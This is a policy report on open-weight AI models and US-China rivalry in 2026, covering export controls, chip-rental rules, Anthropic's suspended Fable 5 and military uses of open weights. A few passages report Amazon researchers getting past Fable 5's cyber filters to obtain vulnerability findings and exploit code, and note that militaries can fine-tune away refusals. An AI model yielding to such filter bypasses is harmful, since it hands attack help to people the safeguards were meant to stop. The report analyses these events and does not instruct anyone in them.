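The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that a follower can still cause alarm. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast recorded soon afterwards, Aqib Zakaria said that everyone in the American AI community was now a little afraid, after months when the United States had seemed to be extending its lead. The release did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from taking precautions, since the pauses at both companies came within weeks of it.

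Open-weight followers have more influence through governments. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, argued that every month counts because the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China. His argument would apply just as well if Chinese developers kept their models closed. Publishing the weights adds to the worry mainly because other developers can build on the Chinese models.

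The leaders also have little reason to assume that followers will be as careful as they are. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. Some followers delay releasing their models, but Z.ai planned to withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, far less than the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example.

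### Can the leaders slow down if followers publish weights?

An agreement to slow down is harder to arrange when trailing developers publish their weights. If a closed developer delays its next model under the agreement, nobody outside the company can continue the work. But anyone with enough computing power can train an open-weight model further, so the agreement has to cover more people, and inspectors may not be able to find them all. American law can still apply to American developers of open-weight models, such as Meta and Amazon, but foreign developers are harder to regulate.

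Inspectors would struggle to verify limits on training even if there were only a few large developers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties limited, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Published weights help a little because anyone can test the finished model's capabilities, but they do not show what the developer is training next.

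Distrust adds to the difficulty. Amodei wants to slow down while tightening restrictions on China's access to chips and American models, so that China does not overtake the United States. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, Alberto reports. This is a security dilemma, because restrictions meant to make a slowdown safe for the United States look to Beijing like a plan to keep China behind, which gives China a reason to speed up.

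Without China's agreement, the American lead limits how long American developers can slow down. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind. If American developers took an extra year to reach a critical level and Chinese developers kept to their present course, the Chinese would reach it five or six months before the Americans.

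ChinaTalk replies that Chinese developers could not keep up their present pace, because much of their speed comes from following the Americans. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training material months later at a much lower price. The article estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If the Americans then delayed by a year, they would still reach the critical level one or two months before the Chinese. If they delayed by two years, they would lose the lead even if Chinese developers had no such help.

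The estimate starts from the American advantage in computing power, which the think tank IFP calculates should give American developers a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, but there is little evidence for that figure. The 13 to 14 months also apply only if Chinese developers lose all American help, but they could keep learning from existing models for some time after the leaders slowed down.

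The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether the leaders delay releases or slow development itself. If they develop new models at the usual speed but release them six months later, followers must wait six months longer to distil them, so the true gap may barely change. This gives society more time before each release, but it doesn't slow the growth of abilities inside the companies, and that growth is what worries Amodei. Limiting computing power or the use of AI in research would slow it, but ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink American developers' lead.

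A blog post, *America First*, makes the same case more simply: a developer that depends on the frontier for its progress can race to keep up without being able to take over. The argument would weaken if followers came to depend less on the leaders. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers have gained most from American models in programming, and a model that programs well enough can help build its successor. A follower with such a model could keep advancing after the leaders slowed down, and so could other followers if it published the weights.

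## Have the United States and China made model release a contest between states?

The United States and China have, to some extent, made model release a contest between states. Both governments see open-weight models as a source of influence abroad, and in late 2026 both moved to control the technology behind them. China proposed export licences for the weights of its most advanced models, and the United States limited Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. But most of these measures aimed to slow the other side down or to protect domestic companies, whereas an arms race requires each side to speed up or take more risk because the other does.

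### From the AI Action Plan to Kimi K3

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House said that open models could set worldwide standards for academic research and parts of business, and concluded that they had "geostrategic value", according to Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*. If hospitals, banks and armies around the world build their software on one country's models, that country may influence technical standards and safety rules for decades.

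In the same year, a committee of American agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. American suppliers need a hard-to-get licence to sell to companies on this list. Listing DeepSeek would have made it harder for the company to buy American technology, but Americans could still have downloaded its weights. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had held off listing the companies to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

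Washington was less cautious with another list. On 8 June the Pentagon added the AI developers Alibaba and Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies it believes support the Chinese military. China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" the next day. On 22 June China banned exports of goods with civilian and military uses to ten American companies and barred its government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, according to *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), a report by the Japanese trade-control organisation CISTEC. The ten companies included makers of drones and aerospace motors, but China's response did not restrict AI.

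On 17 July, the day after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and sharing. He said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance.

Washington's reaction to Kimi K3 was less friendly. On one widely used general index, the model scored three points below the best closed American model. Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter had nearly tripled since January, to almost 60%. On 22 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and Entity List designations against companies whose distillation amounted to theft.

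Officials disagreed about what to do with the models themselves. Rogin and Frankel report that Bessent and Michael Kratsios of the White House favoured a harsher approach, while the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, was more sympathetic to keeping Chinese models available. Opponents of a crackdown argued that it would hurt American developers who use the models and leave other countries' markets to China. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted the United States to compete by offering its own open models.

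Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the debate confused two problems. He worried that Chinese models could carry propaganda or hidden flaws, but closed Chinese models could do so too. Bessent may also have been worried about the economy. AI-related shares accounted for roughly 80% of American stock-market gains in 2025, so cheap Chinese competition for OpenAI or Anthropic could hurt the wider market.

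In mid-November, Chinese developers still feared that Washington would ban their models, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A source at one Chinese developer thought American lawmakers could make it illegal to download and deploy the models. Such a law would probably affect companies most, because they have more to lose from breaking it than anonymous users do.

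### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. Exporters would need a licence for a restricted technology and could not export a prohibited one.

The AI technologies that China prohibits from export include systems that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and models trained on what China classes as "core data", according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Those it restricts include tools for finding software vulnerabilities, certain chip designs and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

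For open-weight developers, the most important entry is the one on the core technology of large models. It covers weights, source code, architecture and methods for making training more efficient. A model falls under it if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

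Press reports listed the three conditions but did not make clear whether a model had to meet all of them. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), and ChinaTalk (2026) both read them as alternatives. The third is by far the broadest, because a model could meet it through its overall performance, a specialised skill, its worldwide use, its safety or the efficiency of its training. The draft does not name the organisations whose rankings count.

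The draft treats the same model differently depending on how foreigners access it. The commerce ministry explained most of these differences in answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How a Chinese company offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | No licence |
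| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | No licence |
| On its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| By giving the weights to a foreign customer | Licence |
| By publishing the weights for everyone | Licence, with automatic approval available |
| Weights that are already public | No licence |

China would therefore regulate publishing weights more heavily than selling access. The ministry said automatic approval would let exports go ahead almost as soon as the company files. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. He expected the paperwork to delay or prevent some partnerships with foreign cloud companies. Automatic approval is available only for restricted technologies,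 so a developer could not use it to publish a model in one of the prohibited categories.

One part of the measure took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires exporters to register any transfer of a listed technology before making it. This covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad and letting a foreign company take control of the company that owns it. ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the Chinese authorities had the deal reversed.

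It is unclear whether a developer has to register before publishing weights for free. The official form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. Registration does not require the government's approval, but the information it provides could show officials which releases they may want to control later.

The consultation ended on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the new catalogue as a proposal. The duty to register lasts until the final version takes effect.

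### Which open-weight models would need a licence?

According to ChinaTalk's count, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the threshold of 10^26 training operations. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that.

The parameter threshold covers more models because Chinese developers design them to use only some of their parameters on each token. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and, going by its name, uses 95 billion per token. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters on every token would reach that total after about 7 trillion tokens.

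ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Kimi K3's weights are already public, so the draft would exempt them, but Moonshot would need a licence for a successor of the same size. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi have no models above the threshold, but each has one near or above 1 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed 2 trillion.

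The top-ten condition could apply to smaller models sooner. DeepSeek overtook Google in August by number of requests on OpenRouter, so if the ministry counts OpenRouter as a measure of worldwide use, DeepSeek's next popular model could need a licence whatever its size. This condition is also harder to avoid than the parameter threshold, which developers can stay under by building slightly smaller models.

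A strong open-weight model might also fall under the entry on finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities, and under the final rules the government might make that decision instead. Models that meet none of the conditions could still be exported freely, and the ministry expects the great majority of AI technology to be in this group.

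### The American rule on renting chips abroad

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have increasingly rented chips in other countries instead, mainly in Southeast Asia. Singh cites an IFP estimate that chips rented abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule against this practice. It took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The same limit applies to companies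 from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting one training run between them.

A chip's total processing performance is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

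At a realistic rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 750 H100s would take about two years to perform the 2 × 10^25 operations used in the largest Chinese training runs. Without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to fine-tune a model or train a small one, but not enough to train a new flagship model in a useful time.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. American companies' data centres there are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates among the affected countries, with an exception for certain approved companies. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must also get permission. BIS guidance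 from 1 December gives some of them until 17 February 2027.

BIS may have to defend the rule in court. It had advised companies that export controls did not cover providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority to control it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now claims that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

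BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. That interpretation fits the division in July, when the Treasury Secretary wanted tougher measures than the Commerce Secretary did.

### How much could the rule slow open-weight developers?

The effect of US curbs on overseas computing will vary by company. Paul Triolo, a consultant, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with China's Huawei to build systems with its Ascend chips, and DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on them in 2027.

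A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all foreign computing power. If computing power were the only limit, losing a quarter of it would lengthen the gap from six months to eight. A gap of more than a year would mean that Moonshot does over half of its work on foreign chips, far above IFP's estimate of the national average.

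Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November but was late by the 26th. The rule had been in force for only a week, and existing data centres had until February to get permission, so other problems probably contributed to the delay. One source told Reuters that the rule could push the release into 2027.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects American barriers to distillation to slow updates of existing Chinese models soon, because developers use other models' outputs mainly in the later stages of training. He expects the American limits on rented chips to delay the next generation of models, because they affect the first and longest stage of training, which needs the most computing power. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but he thinks the shift to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to such restrictions over time. Triolo calls 2027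 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

The rule applies to Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights. It particularly affects open-weight models because most of the best ones come from China. American open-weight developers such as Meta, Amazon and Nvidia don't face the same limit, so the rule could help the United States gain ground in open models as well as closed ones.

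### Is this an arms race?

The clearest case of retaliation came in June, when China punished American companies after the Pentagon listed Chinese ones. The link between the October and November measures is weaker.

China's commerce ministry called its draft a routine update aimed at no particular country. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網, presented it as a response to American chip controls. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in Hong Kong's HK01, argued that China now had bargaining power because it leads in several technologies that others want, while the United States controls hardware. Both explanations could be partly right. Export controls give a government something to trade away in negotiations, and they can also keep foreign buyers from acquiring domestic companies' best technology.

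The American rule was a response to Chinese progress in AI, but probably not to China's draft. BIS wanted to stop companies from "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Washington was also under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before after scrutiny of his ties to one of its former executives, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (Associated Press, 2026).

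The two governments moved in opposite directions on model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes. The Trump administration never enforced that control, and the rule of November 2026 abolished it, a month after China had proposed a control with the same threshold. Washington was still interested in controlling models, since it had ordered Anthropic in June to restrict access to Fable 5. But if each government had been copying the other, both would have tightened their controls on weights.

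Controls like these mostly slow down a rival, whereas in an arms race each side speeds itself up. But controls can also speed up development indirectly. The American chip controls have given China a reason to develop Huawei's chips faster. China's draft rules give developers a reason to publish weights before the rules take effect, because those weights will not need a licence. A developer that cuts short its safety tests to meet that deadline takes more risk because of its own government's rules, not a foreign government's actions.

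The contest would come closest to an arms race if governments pushed developers to publish more dangerous models to win users abroad. The AI Action Plan and Khanna's argument both lean toward such a policy. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* does too, warning that restricting American open-weight models would leave the field to Chinese ones. Meta and Amazon have since released stronger open-weight models and compared them with rivals', but both companies had commercial reasons for this.

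The two governments also cooperated. They agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and Trump and Xi met in November. China still published its draft controls the following month.

Stronger evidence of restraint is that each side left some measures unused. The United States held back the Entity List decision on DeepSeek. On 24 November, eight days after the United States published its chip rule, China extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and other materials that chip and weapons makers need, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The previous suspension lasted a year, but this one lasts only two months, until 27 January 2027. China can therefore threaten to restore the controls again soon, possibly before many American decisions on chip licences are final.

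### Why do Chinese developers publish their weights?

How the contest develops depends partly on why China's developers are so open. Openness may be a state strategy. Just Security reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and argues that Beijing understood before Washington how much influence a country gains when others build on its models. Xi's speech and the promise of automatic approval for open releases both fit this explanation. But the government may have adopted a policy that companies had already chosen. DeepSeek published R1 eighteen months before the speech, and Chinese developers had good commercial reasons to publish, since they needed to win the trust of foreign customers.

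Chinese developers may also publish weights because they are short of chips, and so have less revenue to lose when other companies host their models. If this is the main reason, the American rule should encourage them to keep publishing by making it harder to rent enough chips abroad to serve foreign customers themselves. China's draft, by contrast, discourages publishing because it requires more paperwork for published weights than for API access. A chip shortage cannot fully explain open releases in general, because Meta and Nvidia also publish weights.

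Openness may also end once the models become valuable enough. HK01 reads the draft as the first clear declaration that China's leading technologies are strategic assets for the state to protect. Under the draft, the Chinese government could end the open release of a particular model simply by refusing it automatic approval. Companies may also choose to become less open as their models improve, as Meta did.

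The evidence so far fits a mixture of the first two explanations better than the third, because China still exempts published weights and promises quick approval for new ones. If Moonshot's next flagship has more than 2 trillion parameters and comes out after the rules take effect, quick approval would suggest that Beijing still values openness even for China's best models, and a long delay or a refusal that the open phase is ending.

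## Who can cut off or change a model that others depend on?

The provider of a closed model can withdraw it, change it or monitor its use, and the provider's government can order it to do so. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. Nobody can switch off a downloaded open-weight model this way, but its users may still depend on a foreign company for the next version. The order strengthened calls in Europe and Canada for independence from American AI. In the most prominent purchase that followed, the French government bought a French company's proprietary models rather than open-weight ones.

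### Two kinds of dependence

Customers of a closed model depend on the provider every time they use it. If the provider changes the model, the customers' software can start to behave differently even though they changed nothing. A downloaded model stays the same until its user alters it.

Dependence on an open-weight developer builds up more slowly. A downloaded copy keeps working but falls behind as other models improve, and the developer may never publish a successor. When Meta replaced Llama with a closed model in April 2026, companies that had built on Llama kept their copies but had to wait until August for new weights from Meta. China's proposed export licences could also leave users of Chinese models without new weights. They could switch to another developer's weights, but would have to repeat their fine-tuning and testing.

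| How the user runs the model | Who can cut it off or change it | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model over the internet | The developer, its cloud partners and their governments | Switch to a different model |
| Open-weight model rented from a cloud company | The cloud company and its government | Move the same model to another host |
| Open-weight model on the user's own computers | Nobody outside, but the developer may stop publishing new versions | Keep using the model and adapt it |

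### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. The public got Fable 5, which had filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations to help them defend software.

Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, a letter from the Commerce Department, covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Amazon's cloud service also withdrew them in every region at Anthropic's request, according to The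 Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*.

Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have built much around it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model were most at risk.

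The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Accounts differ widely on how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much narrower technique that got the model to identify some vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

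Anthropic says all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it had some outside support from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

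On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to approved American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but left Fable 5 blocked. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the filter stops a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic had also decided at launch to keep customers' Fable data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. In less than a month, Anthropic had monitored customers' use of Fable, withdrawn the model and changed it.

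The government could also influence a release without issuing an order. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Is access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets it place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for that fear, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever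 their country.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a hosted model fits this definition poorly, because users send and receive text without seeing the weights or the code. BIS, the department's export-control office, had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export.

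The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access amounts to releasing the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government's case is stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

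On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

Published weights are harder for a government to control this way. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and the Biden administration's control on weights covered only closed models. Even if a new order covered an open-weight model, copies already abroad would keep working.

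### How allied governments responded

The order treated America's allies the same as its adversaries. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). The Commission had been preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supplies of AI chips and critical minerals (Euronews, 2026). President Macron of France called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist" (Grenada Chronicle). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*).

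Many Europeans called the order a "kill switch", but the legal scholar Théodore Christakis disagrees. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) argues that the order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. The known facts support him, since the order followed a specific report and lasted 18 days. His argument matters for predicting whether Washington would use such a power to pressure an ally. It is less reassuring to a hospital or bank that needs the model every day, because an order issued for good reasons interrupts service just as much.

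The order in which access returned also put allies at a disadvantage. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Countries that use a foreign closed model to defend their networks may therefore lose it during a security scare, when they need it most.

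### OpenAI and Cursor

A supplier can also cut off a company because it distrusts the company's new owner. Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several developers. In August 2026 SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then.

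OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited a contract with Twitter that was broken after Elon Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI also had a competitive reason to avoid supplying SpaceX, which its announcement did not mention.

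The cut-off never took full effect. OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The tool, by then called Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained the GPT-6 family. If OpenAI withheld new models as it had announced, the tool's users went without GPT-6 Astra for about three months.

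OpenAI has not fully explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI wanted the revenue from a popular tool before its stock-market listing. A supplier has a reason to negotiate because it loses income when it cuts off a large customer, whereas a government that orders a cut-off does not lose that income directly. Cursor also had 76 days' notice, while Anthropic's customers had none.

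Customers have little legal protection when a provider cuts off their access to a model. European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

Open weights would have given Cursor more security only under a suitable licence. Under the MIT licence, Cursor could have kept offering a model regardless of who owned the company. Ergo's licence would have required Cursor, as part of a large group, to get a separate agreement, which Amazon could have refused.

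### What open weights offer armed forces

Armed forces keep their most sensitive networks isolated from the internet. They can install an open-weight model on such a network, where the developer can neither read their requests nor switch the model off. They can hire several contractors to run and improve it, and replace any of them without changing the model. They can also fine-tune it on secret material and remove refusals that hinder their work, such as a refusal to discuss weapons.

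Closed developers can meet some of these needs by installing a model on the customer's own isolated network. That makes a sudden cut-off harder, but the developer still decides what the contract allows and when to supply a better version.

In November 2024 Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Researchers with ties to the Chinese military had adapted the model in breach of Meta's terms, and Meta could not take it away from them.

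A military that runs its own copy of a model is independent of the developer, but it has to find and repair faults without the developer's help, and it needs enough hardware and skilled staff. If the model's origin is uncertain, the military also has to check it for hidden flaws, which is difficult. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by several months, and most of them are Chinese. The Pentagon would be unlikely to trust a Chinese model such as Kimi with secret work, so its realistic choices are American models such as Ergo, Muse Spark Open and gpt-oss. The Chinese military can choose from stronger domestic models.

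People who use an open-weight model through its developer's website lose most of these advantages. If Anthropic is right about the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude, a Kimi user with ties to the Chinese military unknowingly sent surveillance records to an American company.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the American military had a different problem with a closed model, because the supplier would not allow certain uses. Anthropic reportedly refused to let the government use its technology for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (The Indian Express). Negotiations failed, and in March the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

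The immediate cause of the June order was Amazon's report, and a different department issued the order. Its timing still makes it look like part of this conflict, and DW described it as a major escalation. By the end of June the relationship had improved. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with government testers and computing power for joint research. The government had cleared Mythos 5 to protect American infrastructure, three months after the Pentagon had called Anthropic a risk. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

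An open-weight model under a permissive licence would have avoided the original dispute, because its developer could not have refused particular uses. Whether that would be better is debatable, since a developer's refusal is one of the few outside checks on how a military uses AI, but it also lets a private company overrule an elected government on defence. The dispute gave the Pentagon only a weak reason to prefer open weights, because it could look for another closed developer with looser terms.

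### Did governments and companies move to open weights?

The French government has acted on these worries. On 16 June its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced a civil service assistant based on Mistral's models, and cited the loss of access to Anthropic's models as proof that France needed its own tools. Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* reports that one million of France's 2.6 million civil servants will receive the assistant.

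However, the project was well under way before the American order. The state had agreed to test Mistral's models in 2025, and a trial with 10,000 licences began that December, according to DITP's *Expérimentation de l’Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026). The order may still have helped Lecornu to justify a large roll-out.

France also chose proprietary models over open weights for the trial. Under the agreement published by the French Ministry of the Economy (2025), Mistral's models run on dedicated computers with the French cloud company Outscale. This protects officials against an American order to cut off access, since neither company is American. But they still depend on Mistral. In a question in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy pointed out that Mistral's main investors are not European and complained that the government had not disclosed where the full version of the assistant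 would run. The host matters as much as the model, because American companies control about 70% of the European cloud market.

Lecornu also said that a French company, ChapsVision, would replace the American firm Palantir at France's domestic intelligence agency. Palantir replied that it had renewed its contract in late 2025 for several years and that the contract was still fully in effect. A government can therefore announce that it is replacing a foreign supplier long before it does so.

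Other evidence is mixed. Mistral was already in talks to nearly double its valuation, to €20 billion, before the order. Its Canadian competitor Cohere reported a "huge" amount of interest afterwards, but that interest may not lead to sales. Switzerland's Apertus came out nine months before the order, and its published data and training code give users more independence than weights alone. The Decoder notes that European AI companies have fallen behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and power generation, which limits how quickly any of these programmes could replace American models.

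Companies on Vercel's service used open-weight models far more in the summer of 2026. But that use had been growing since the spring, and stronger, cheaper models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out around the same time as the order. A breakdown by country would help separate the causes. If companies were mainly worried about American cut-offs, those outside the United States should have moved to open-weight models faster than American companies did after 12 June.

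## How long do defenders have before open-weight models can find the same flaws?

Open-weight models have taken about four to seven months to match older closed models at cyberattacks, but by early December 2026, eight months after Claude Mythos Preview was announced, no independent test had shown an open-weight model matching it. The preparation window is the time defenders have to fix flaws between a closed model gaining an attack capability and an open-weight model matching it. So far it has been too short for most of that work. By November, maintainers had released fixes for only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

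### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

A flaw remains dangerous until people have completed five steps. Someone finds it, confirms it, and reports it to the maintainer (the person or company responsible for the software). The maintainer then writes and publishes a repair, called a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

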